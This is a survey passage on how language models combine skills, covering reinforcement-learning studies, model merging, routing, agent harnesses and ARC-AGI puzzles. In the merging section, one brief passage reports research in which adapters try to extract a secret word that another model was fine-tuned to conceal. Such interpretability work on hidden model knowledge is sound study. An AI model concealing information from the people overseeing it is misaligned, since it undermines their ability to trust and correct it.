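Using their mathematics benchmark OMEGA, Sun and colleagues found that training a model on separate skills did little to help it combine them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on pairs of skills, using problems that needed one skill or the other, and then tested it on problems that needed both. After training, the model often scored over 69% on the single skills. Its score on one of them, counting shapes formed by rotating polygons, rose nearly 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, it usually gained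 about 6 points or nothing. For example, training it to find common divisors of whole numbers and to find roots of polynomials did not help it find common divisors of polynomials.

The result resembles Yuan and colleagues' finding that training on single functions doesn't teach a model to chain them. But OMEGA was designed to avoid problems that a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other, so many of its combined problems require something harder than computing g(f(x)). The model also hadn't mastered every skill. Its accuracy at matching patterns of letters rose only from 6% to 22%, so it couldn't be expected to solve problems that combined this skill with another.

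Two of the pairings did better, gaining 7.5 and 15 points on the combined problems. When the researchers replaced one skill in the training with a similar one, the gain fell substantially, and replacing both often removed or reversed it. They concluded that reinforcement learning can help a model combine skills if the skills are closely related and the model has practised them enough.

A few months later, Sun, Cao and colleagues got much better results with computer programs. In one of their tasks, the model writes a program that simulates objects bouncing inside a polygon and reports where they are at a given time. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from each of six kinds of simulation, including ones with moving containers, rotating containers, gravity and several objects. For roughly the first 200 training steps, almost no program passed all its tests, and then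 the share that did jumped to about 70%.

The model had not trained on any combination of the six. Even so, 60% to 70% of the programs it wrote for new combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, passed every test, compared with almost none before training. Unlike in the string experiment, practising the parts separately was enough for the model to learn to combine them.

The researchers' explanation is that parts of a program combine "structurally", while OMEGA's problems require the model to combine skills "strategically". If one section of a program moves the container and another applies gravity, the model mostly has to put both in the same program, and the computer calculates their joint effect. But to find a common divisor of two polynomials, the model has to work out that factoring them will help, and neither kind of training problem demonstrates that.

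The explanation is plausible, and it fits the fact that language models are trained on a lot of code in which programmers have joined sections like these. But nobody has tested it directly, and the two studies used different models and different amounts of training. The simulation model was also limited, with a success rate that stayed below 10% on the hardest versions of the single-skill problems.

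### Which expressions a model learns to build

How hard it is to combine the same few skills also depends on how they are arranged. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, where the basic skills are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

They drew each solution as a tree, with the last operation at the top and the calculations that feed into it below. With four numbers, the tree is balanced if the last operation joins two pairs, as in (A + B) ÷ (C − D). It is left-heavy if the first three numbers form one side, as in (A + B − C) ÷ D, and right-heavy if the last three do, as in A ÷ (B − C ÷ D).

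Ordinary Countdown collections contain far too many sums. There are 120 ways to generate A + B + C + D by arranging the numbers and brackets, but only one way to generate A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). The researchers therefore chose the form of the expression first and then found numbers to fit it, so that every form was about equally common. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models learned balanced expressions first and right-heavy ones last. These figures show how often the answers of each shape were correct when the last operation was division:

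| Shape | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute models' difficulty with right-heavy expressions to a "lookahead bottleneck". For example, 24 can be made from 3, 3, 8 and 8 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A language model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to dividing 8 by something before it has written the calculation that produces one third. Models that learned by imitating solutions acquired the expression shapes in a different order, so the puzzles alone don't determine the order. Larger models had less difficulty, and when the last operation was subtraction, the largest was slightly better at right-heavy expressions than at left-heavy ones.

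The models also solved some puzzles longer than those they had practised. With 32 attempts, they solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six. OMEGA calls this exploratory generalisation, because the model uses familiar operations more times.

To test compositional generalisation separately, the researchers removed A ÷ B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number expression that extends it. The smallest model learned to use these forms anyway, starting with the three-number one. Before training, it could already write such expressions, but hardly ever for the puzzles that needed them. Whether training created a skill or amplified an existing one therefore has no simple answer in this case, because the model could already produce the form but its ability to tell when to use it was weak or absent.

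### Where the first successful combinations come from

Most of these results depend on what the model could do before reinforcement learning started. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled this by inventing an arithmetic of eleven numbers with scrambled names and teaching it to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In some problems the model had to find the result of several operations on a starting number, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result.

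The model learned from worked solutions that ran forwards through the operations, backwards, or a mixture of the two. It then had reinforcement learning on problems with more steps. These were its scores on the longer problems:

| Solutions the model had learned from | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

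When the model could already use both methods, it quickly learned to work forwards on the first kind of problem and backwards on the second. It never discovered the other method if it started with only one. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing between methods it already had, which supports the view that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills.

In a second experiment, the model solved chains of problems in which the answer to one problem became part of the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts substantially improved the model's accuracy if it had already learned from worked examples of two-part chains, but produced no improvement if it had learned only the separate problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with the string experiment, where the model had no worked examples of chains.

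The results may conflict because the reward training began with different numbers of parts. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could already solve occasionally. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with at least three parts, and their training algorithm compared eight answers to each problem. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, about 57% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, but if it succeeds 0.1% of the time, fewer than 1% do. A model that had never chained problems may have received too few rewards to learn from. Giving that model reinforcement learning on two-part chains first would test this explanation.

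If this is right, amplification can produce abilities that the model practically lacked. In the string experiment, the model occasionally succeeded on pairs before training. Training made those successes more frequent, and the habit it strengthened also worked on longer chains that the model had almost never solved.

The order of training also matters. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a model answers questions about invented people by combining facts it has memorised with facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt may name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model has to remember who that editor's business partner is and what the partner does. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B either on the two skills separately or on questions that needed both, and tested it on questions that needed both:

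| Fine-tuning | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences | Relations absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Training a model to imitate combined answers worked very well, except on questions involving a relation (a link such as "business partner" or "spouse") that it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers then applied reinforcement learning to combined questions, the model that had started with separate skills improved greatly, while the one that had imitated combined answers gained almost nothing. On unfamiliar relations, the model that had started with separate skills ended up ahead however the researchers divided the data between the two stages.

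Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model must master the separate skills before reinforcement learning can combine them. But their separate skills already involved some composition, because the questions that used only memorised facts, or only facts from the prompt, required the model to link two to five facts in a row. The model had therefore practised chaining within each source, and only switching between sources was new. This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, whose model also needed some experience of chaining.

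Developers can also create practice in combining skills from problems they already have. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems with checkable answers into harder ones, then trains models on these with reinforcement learning.

### Why practising single steps may not be enough

A model can be good at every step of a task and still fail at the whole task. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* using data structures, such as lists, which programs use to store information. Inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 4, 3], because programmers count positions from zero. A combined task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

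One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning on single operations, and another on whole sequences. Both copies got better at single operations, but only the one trained on sequences got much better at sequences. The difference was larger when insertions and deletions alternated, and largest when the model had to divide a list, process the pieces separately and merge the results. On that task, the copy trained on single operations did almost every step correctly, but its score on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero as the lists got longer.

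He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the chance of failure:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C_T\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations during training, $T$ is the number of steps, and $C_T$ measures how well the training covers the situations that arise in a whole task. If coverage is perfect, $C_T$ equals $T$, so a 1% error rate means at most a 30% chance of failure over 30 steps. If some situation is ten times rarer in training than in the task, $C_T$ is at least 300, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. For example, after several insertions and deletions, a model may have to continue from a state that rarely came up in single-step training.

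Learning single operations from sequences is easier because every sequence begins with a single operation. If a mistake in that first operation always ruins the final answer, a model that usually completes sequences must usually get it right. Early evidence from a more practical task shows a similar pattern. When He and colleagues trained models to call software functions, practice with requests that needed several calls also helped with single calls, but practice with single calls didn't help much with requests that needed several.

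Together, the successes and failures suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills if it already has the parts and some of its early attempts at combining them succeed. Practice on short combinations usually provides those early successes. The model didn't need this practice for the simulation programs, perhaps because it already knew how to join sections of code. Models also combine skills better when one skill can use another's result directly than when they have to work out why two skills belong together. All the trained models in these experiments had 8 billion weights or fewer, so the numbers are a poor guide to what the strongest systems can combine, but larger models learn from rewards in much the same way.

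### When the parts are not enough

The results are much weaker when a problem needs an operation or strategy that the model hasn't learned. One of OMEGA's training tasks is to solve polynomial equations by listing possible fractions and testing each one. A test problem is to solve

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

No fraction solves this equation. It can be solved by substituting $x = t - 2/t$, a step that practice at testing fractions does not suggest. The substitution gives $t^5 - 32/t^5 = 4$, which is a quadratic equation in $t^5$. One solution is $t^5 = 8$, so $x = \sqrt[5]{8} - \sqrt[5]{4}$.

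On problems of this type, the trained model's accuracy was often 0%. It gained 10 points in one of the seven categories, but its written reasoning showed that it was still using the familiar method on problems easy enough for that to work. Training could also lower accuracy. On problems about the rank of a matrix (how many of its rows are independent), accuracy rose 56 points on the familiar kind but fell from 70% to 40% on the kind that called for a new approach. Rewarding the usual method had apparently made the model less likely to try another.

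The bouncing simulations seemed to have the same limit. The trained model almost always failed on special cases, such as an object that repeats the same path forever. Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute these failures to needing a new kind of solution. That isn't certain, since a correct simulator should handle a repeating path like any other, and the failures may partly come from small numerical errors or awkward collisions.

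A test by He and colleagues is easier to interpret. They trained a model to build binary search trees, which store numbers so that smaller ones go to the left and larger ones to the right. They then asked it to build KD-trees, which organise points with two coordinates. This requires one more operation, splitting a group of points along a chosen coordinate. The earlier training helped only slightly, whereas training directly on KD-trees helped much more. The model could therefore learn the task but couldn't work out the missing operation from what it knew about search trees.

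Even here, a missing operation may not fully explain the result. The model also gained little when the researchers presented the original search-tree task as a story about patients booking appointments. That version needed no new operation on the tree, so the model only had to recognise a familiar problem in an unfamiliar description.

Reinforcement learning may still be able to teach a model something it could not do before. Sun, Cao and colleagues also tested a model on puzzles based on the video game Manufactoria, using a programming language they had invented for them. The model writes a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The program can only remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and choose its next step based on the colour at the front. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours.

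Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 0.03%. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because every answer earned a reward of zero. The researchers therefore began by rewarding the model for each test case its programs passed, and after about 100 steps switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For another 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved all of them.

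This is hard to describe as making existing answers more frequent, since there were practically none. The model may still have built the solution from skills it already had, such as following conditional instructions. It also trained on the same family of puzzles it was tested on, so the result shows that a model can learn a new procedure, but not whether it could learn it by training on other kinds of tasks.

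Partial rewards didn't always work, either. On a harder family of puzzles, the model learned to pass more of the individual test cases but never produced a complete solution. Practice on other puzzles helped only if they were closely related to the target puzzles. Before attempting the sequence puzzles, one copy of the model practised recognising patterns of colours, and another practised reading the colours as binary numbers. The two kinds of practice were about equally difficult, but only the copy that practised recognising patterns went on to master the sequence puzzles.

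## Joining separate models, tools and model calls into one system

In those reinforcement learning experiments, one set of weights had to hold all the skills and combine them. Developers can also build a system from separate parts, as DeepMind did when it used search to connect AlphaGo's networks. They can use a router to send each piece of input to the parts that suit it, merge the weights of several models arithmetically into one model, or write software that splits a task among several model calls and combines the results.

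### Routing between parts

Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks in 2015 to answer questions about pictures. Each module was a small network that did one task, such as finding an object or naming a property. A program analysed the grammar of each question to select the modules and connect them. For "What colour is the tie?", one module found the tie and passed its location to another, which named the colour. This is g(f(x)) with learned functions, and a new question could use the same modules in a different order.

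In 2018 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues tested several kinds of network on questions about unfamiliar pairings of familiar objects. Module networks did much better than the others, but only if people had connected the modules suitably. When the networks had to learn the connections during training, they often learned ones that didn't generalise.

Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest language models, have no such plan. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe how they work. Some layers of the network contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that learns along with them. For each token, the router scores all $N$ experts, runs only the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

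$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

$E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router leaves out. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model of this kind, runs a quarter of its experts for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6%. The main purpose of leaving experts out is to save computation. The router chooses again for every token in every layer that has experts, so no expert handles a whole question.

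The word "expert" suggests that one expert handles biology and another handles law, but researchers disagree about whether experts divide work in anything like this way. Some early studies of multilingual models found experts that mostly served particular languages. But *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites later evidence that routing matches human subject categories only weakly, and argues that a "standing committee" of experts works on every subject. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label hundreds of experts based on the text that affected each one most, then checked the labels on new text. They concluded that experts do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

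Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They measured how much each neuron inside the experts contributes when a model reads chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese or code, then selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most for each subject. Two text samples on the same subject had 58% to 74% of their selected neurons in common, compared with 15% to 24% for samples on different subjects and about 6% expected by chance.

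So the models do have specialised parts, but these parts don't match the experts. Neurons for one subject cluster in some experts, which the router uses more often for that subject, but those experts also contain neurons for other subjects. The router's choices therefore show the specialisation only roughly.

Zhou and colleagues also followed three families of open models through training. The ranking of neurons by importance kept shifting during pretraining but hardly changed afterwards, when the correlation between successive rankings was above 0.99. That fits the view that later training mostly uses parts that pretraining built, though the rankings may also have changed less because the later stages are much shorter.

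Mixture-of-experts models show that a network can divide its work among specialised parts that no engineer designed. They are poor evidence that separately made specialists can work together, because their parts and router learn together from the same data.

### Adding weights together

Model merging takes models that people trained separately and turns them into one. Developers start with a base model and fine-tune separate copies on different skills. Each copy's weights move a little away from the base, and merging adds up the movements:

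$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i} \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta$ is all of a model's weights, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much of model $i$'s change to include. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in a mathematics model and 0.47 in a coding model. With both $\lambda$s at 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.55. This method, called task arithmetic, needs no further training. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes the reasons for its success as poorly understood.

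Many experiments merge adapters instead of whole models. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a base model. The base model's weights stay fixed, so the adapter contains only the changes from fine-tuning.

A merged model may keep each parent model's skill but be unable to use the two together. Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, pointed out that most earlier work on language tasks had tested only whether merged models kept their skills. They merged an adapter for mathematics with one for code, using a small sample of both training sets to learn how much of each adapter to use in each layer. They tested the merged model on word problems with awkwardly large numbers, which it could solve by writing a short program.

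The merged model solved 21.1% of the problems, compared with 14.2% for the mathematics parent, 8.0% for the code parent, 5.9% for the base model and 18.8% for a single adapter trained on both datasets. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must have solved some problems that neither parent could. If both parents still solved everything the base model did, together they solved at most 14.2 + 8.0 − 5.9, or 16.3%. Without that assumption they could have solved up to 22.2%, so the argument isn't conclusive, but the parents could have matched the merged model only if they had solved almost none of the same problems.

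Merging also works well for combining mathematical skill with skill in another language. *Model Merging* (2026) reports merging an English mathematics model with versions of the same base model fine-tuned for Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese. The merged models beat both of their source models by 10% to 20% on school mathematics problems translated into those languages.

Facts are much harder to combine. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on who lives where. They used real names but false facts, so the base model couldn't already know them. They then asked where a person's spouse lives. Accuracy stayed below 10% whether they averaged the two adapters or used a router to select between them, even when they prompted the model to reason step by step.

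They explain this with a proof about a simplified, one-layer model. Each adapter responds to questions that resemble its own training questions. A question about a spouse's home resembles both adapters' training questions, so it partly triggers both. The model then blends their answers instead of passing the first adapter's answer to the second.

Chen and colleagues then added worked two-step examples about invented people to the training data of both adapters. With a router, accuracy on the original questions rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%, depending on the base model. Accuracy was between 9% and 35% when only one adapter was trained on the examples, and at most 12% when both were trained on them without the written-out reasoning. The adapters already held the right facts, but the combined model also needed practice at chaining them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model needed similar practice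 before reinforcement learning could help it.

Vision models show a similar contrast. In *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged text-only specialists into models that also take pictures. Merging in an instruction-following specialist raised scores on picture tasks by 28.1 points on average, and merging in a Chinese or Japanese specialist raised them by 3.4. Mathematics specialists added about one point on the mathematical part of one benchmark, and more than half of the merges lowered scores on another. Xu and colleagues suggest that solving a geometry problem requires reading the diagram and reasoning about it together. Their merged models got somewhat better at the reasoning but often worse at questions that depend on looking carefully.

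These results may mean that merging works best when the skills can operate side by side. A model can write in Dutch and do arithmetic at the same time. But answering the spouse question requires the result of one step before the next can begin, and adding weights together doesn't connect the steps.

Training one model on two skills together can also produce an ability that merging separately trained models does not. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studied adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One adapter had learned to classify that activity, a second had learned to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third had trained on both tasks. The test, which none of the adapters had practised, was to extract a secret word that the other model had been fine-tuned to conceal. Neither of the first two adapters got more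 than 9.5% right, and merges of the two got between 6.2% and 12.6%, but the jointly trained adapter got 23.7%.

No choice of $\lambda$s could have closed the gap. Zhou and Rodolà found the weighted sum of the parents' changes that came closest to the joint adapter's changes, and it accounted for only 37% of them, measured by squared size. The remainder scored 0% on its own, but the score rose steadily as they added it back. The best merge kept 84% of the joint adapter's classification skill, so a developer who tested only the trained skills would have thought the merge had succeeded.

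### Parts that fit only the partners they trained with

Learned parts can be joined through the prompt without changing the model's weights. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), each skill is a soft prompt, a short block of learned numbers placed in front of the input. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each neighbouring pair, turning that result into 66747328. Other skills edit records. To combine two skills, the researchers put both blocks in front of the same input and told the model which to apply first.

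Across seven models, average accuracy was never above 7.6% when the model had to use two skills in a single call. When the model instead applied one skill, wrote out the result, and applied the other skill in a new call, accuracy was between 88% and 100%, so it did have the individual skills.

The researchers then trained skills alongside the blocks they would later work with, which raised accuracy on the two models tested to 98.0% and 95.3%. But when they replaced the partner block with another that did the same job about as well, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The skills had adapted to one particular partner, so a library of them could not be freely recombined.

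*Skill Neologisms* (2026) had reported success with a similar method, in which a model combined two independently learned writing skills in one text. The two results can be reconciled. In the writing test, Skill-Mix, neither skill needs the other's result. *When Skills Fail to Compose* also repeated the earlier method on digits and found that accuracy was 44% to 90% with the skills in one order but about 13% in the other, a difference that an average would hide.

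In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, Ge (2026) kept each skill in a separate adapter and let the model switch adapters partway through a job. The jobs involved converting a data file and then writing a program to process it. Some used Fauxjson or Fauxthon, versions of the data format JSON and the programming language Python with their symbols and keywords swapped. A single adapter trained on both notations performed best on each one separately but failed all 200 jobs, apparently because it could no longer handle ordinary JSON and Python. With a tool for switching adapters, the model completed 116. When it could only hand work to specialised subagents, it completed 59.

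Ge also used the model's success rates on each part alone to predict its success on jobs that combined them. With a fixed rule for switching, the model completed 18 of 50 jobs that used only Fauxjson and 30 of 50 that used only Fauxthon. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected total of about 11 of 50 jobs that used both, and the model completed 8. When the model decided for itself when to switch, the same calculation gives 22, and it completed 4. This was a single run with one model, but the second gap is too large to be explained by chance.

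### Why wholes fail when the parts work

The simplest explanation of why a combined system fails is that the success rates of its steps multiply. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only about 36% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues used this kind of compounding error to explain why language models did so badly at tasks such as multiplying long numbers. They also argued that the models were matching pieces of solutions from their training data instead of following a general procedure.

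A study of web pages can be used to check how far compounding goes. In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pages from familiar components, such as forms and search boxes, and gave models tasks that each involved all the components on a page. Over 100 tasks for each number of components, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% with three components to 19% with eight, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97% to 46%.

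If each component had the same chance of going wrong however many others were present, Qwen3-8B's success rate with eight would be

$$0.85^{8/3} \approx 0.65$$

If errors were independent, Qwen3-8B would therefore have succeeded about 65% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini about 92%. Qwen3-8B's success rate per component instead fell from about 95% to about 81% on pages with more components. The calculation assumes that the components on large pages were no harder than those on small ones. Even so, the shortfall is so large that the components must have interfered with one another. Both models are small, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so stronger models may handle far more components before they start to fail.

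The researchers also tried dividing the page. The model picked a smaller goal, extracted the relevant part of the page, and tried an action there. A script tested the action in a simulated copy. The model then attempted the full page with its successful actions as examples. With eight components, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose to 61% and GPT-4o-mini's to 88%, close to the rates expected from independent errors alone. Some of that improvement must come from practising and checking, not just from seeing less at a time.

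On realistic websites, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the experience from divided pages. Its success rate rose from 12.1% to 21.0%, while training on whole pages with correct rewards raised it to only 14.8%. Even after the better training, the model failed at about four tasks in five.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found one likely cause of interference. They picked questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, and put several unrelated ones in the same prompt, so a mistake on one should not have caused a mistake on another. Accuracy still fell by more than the error rates for single questions would predict. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on hard science questions when it got ten at a time.

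The models were thinking less about each question. If $T(k)$ is the amount of reasoning a model writes about a question when there are $k$ questions in the prompt, then roughly

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{m}$$

The typical value of $m$ was −0.54, so with ten questions, each got about 29% of the reasoning it would have got alone. Most responses filled less than a quarter of what the model could handle, so the models weren't running out of space. Every question lost about the same proportion of its reasoning. Easy questions still had enough and were answered correctly, while those that needed long reasoning were answered wrongly. Forcing a model to stop reasoning early led to errors on the same kinds of question, so the shorter reasoning probably caused the errors.

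This can't be the whole explanation. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues don't know why models shorten their reasoning, they measured its length only in open models, and they tested only unrelated questions of the same type. *CDR-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step data cleaning, reports that the kind of work matters as well as the amount. Models did much worse when they had to satisfy several requirements at once or fill in every field of a form correctly. Their performance dropped only slightly when the steps went from coarse to fine, such as noticing a false statement and then correcting it.

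### How a Recursive Language Model divides a task

If crowding causes many of the failures, one remedy is to never show a model the whole task. In most agents, however, the harness adds every action and result to one growing record, and the model reads all of it before each step. After a hundred steps, the record may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study a harness called a Recursive Language Model (RLM), which works differently. Suppose the task is to count how many of 10,000 customer messages are complaints:

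1. The harness stores the messages in a programming environment, outside the prompt. The main model, called the root, gets the question and can look at a small slice of the messages.
2. The root writes a program that splits the messages into batches of, say, 50.
3. For each batch, the program calls a language model with a short prompt that asks which messages are complaints. Each call starts fresh and contains nothing about the other batches.
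4. The program stores the answers and adds them up, so the root doesn't have to read them all.
5. The root looks at the total, and either writes another program or gives its answer.

The root can write the same program for 80,000 messages. The loop runs eight times as long, but the root's prompt hardly changes and each call still contains 50 messages. Zhang and colleagues call such a task "locally in-distribution", meaning that every call gets a familiar kind of input even though the task as a whole is unlike anything in training.

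They tested this by training Qwen3-30B-A3B with reinforcement learning on short versions of six kinds of task, then testing it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the longest task, the model had to find particular items in 2 to 4 million tokens of text after training on 32,000 to 64,000. For the RLM, they trained only the root's behaviour. The RLM's scores on the long tasks rose together with its scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster, but much less of the improvement carried over to the long ones.

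Another harness let the model write programs but not call other models from inside them. It did well on tasks that code alone can solve, such as following links through a network, but worse on tasks that required reading and judging each piece of the input. Calling models from inside the program therefore mattered mainly for tasks that code alone couldn't solve.

The RLM's training also transferred to new subjects when the solution had the same structure. Training on sorting questions by topic improved it at identifying spam, training on finding documents with a similar writing style improved it at finding similar mathematics problems, and training on the opinions in Twitter posts improved it at finding errors in transcripts from language models. It generalised better than the other harnesses in all three cases. The skill that transferred was splitting up a collection and comparing the results,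 which the root had learned. The model that it called could already recognise spam.

### What the parts, the learned decomposition and the harness each contribute

Zhang and colleagues also tried eight harder benchmarks, most of which use very long documents or large collections. These are the average scores:

| System | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
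| Harness with programs but no further model calls | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| RLM harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM after reinforcement learning on the six short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM after reinforcement learning on tailored tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM after imitating solutions to tailored tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

The last system, RLM-27B, scored 12.4 points higher (a 26.9% relative gain) than the same model in the same harness before training, and it used about half as many tokens.

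For the stronger model, the harness alone added 15.6 points, more than the training did. But over half of that gain came from one benchmark, a search through about 456 million tokens of documents. No model can take in that much text at once, so the model scored 0 without a harness and 64.8 with one. On this benchmark, the harness gave the model access to the documents as well as a way to divide the work. On the other seven benchmarks, the harness raised the average from about 35 to 43.

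The same harness lowered the weaker model's score from 22.6 to 15.3. A harness that lets a model write programs and delegate work is only useful if the model can already do both fairly well. The harness's contribution therefore depends on the model and can't be treated as a fixed share of the system's ability.

Learning when to delegate also made a big difference. The harness always allowed Qwen3.8-27B to call another model, but before training it did so in only 43% of its attempts, compared with 97% for the trained RLM-27B. Most of this had to be taught with the target tasks in mind, since reinforcement learning on the six short tasks raised the stronger model's average by only 2.4 points.

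The training relied heavily on a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. For each benchmark, the researchers gave it some examples that weren't in the test. It wrote a program that could solve them, then invented practice tasks with different content that the same program would solve. Qwen3.8-27B learned from about 9,500 solutions, most of which showed only the root's part of the work. In some of the practice tasks, the calls to other models were fake and returned prepared answers. This is an efficient way to train one component of a system, but it means RLM-27B did not discover most of its ways of dividing these tasks. Its score is therefore better evidence that a model can learn and reuse a decomposition than that a model can find one for a kind of task nobody anticipated.

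Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RLM-27B could combine whole solutions. They chose 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and linked them in random chains of four, where solving one task revealed the next. If its errors were independent, it would have finished at least 90% of the chains, since it also got two tries at each task. It finished 55.2%. By default it worked through all four tasks in one record, so the crowding that had occurred within single tasks now occurred across the chain.

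The researchers then trained the model to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the whole system, which raised the figure to 77.5%. Suggesting this in the prompt without the training lowered the figure to 47.2%. The harness allowed recursion from the start, but the model had to learn how to use it.

Almost all the evidence for dividing tasks in this way comes from tasks that divide easily. A person can count complaints or search documents in batches, and the hard part is keeping track. The polynomial equation that needed the substitution $x = t - 2/t$ is hard because the solver has to think of that substitution. A fresh call might produce an idea that the model missed when its prompt was crowded, but splitting the problem into more calls won't help if no call can produce the idea.

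## Tests of general ability: unfamiliar puzzles and scores that rise together

RLM-27B trained on tasks that a stronger model had designed to resemble its benchmarks. Developers can prepare a system for almost any test they know about, so a high score may reflect that preparation more than the system's general ability. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead of how much it can already do.

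Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills across a range of tasks, given what the system knew at the start and how much practice it had. Leaving out the weights that the paper attaches to each term, the idea is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

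The difficulty of generalising is high when the practice reveals little about how to solve the test.

Skill at Go alone doesn't show intelligence in this sense, because developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at one game by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. A person who played five games a day for 40 years would play about 73,000 games. AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than any person, but it played 4.9 million practice games, about 67 times as many, and none of them would have helped it play checkers.

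The definition is harder to apply to a language model because nobody knows how much relevant experience its pretraining text contained. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, block one another and can be inside or outside something.

### Grid puzzles

Chollet released the first set, ARC-AGI-1 (for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives typical rules, such as letting objects fall as if pulled by gravity or removing everything except the largest structure. The rule changes with every puzzle, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

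ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles often require applying several rules in sequence. For example, the solver might have to remove everything except the largest shape and then let that shape fall. This is g(f(x)), but the solver also has to discover f and g from a few examples that show only the final result. According to the benchmark series' latest technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

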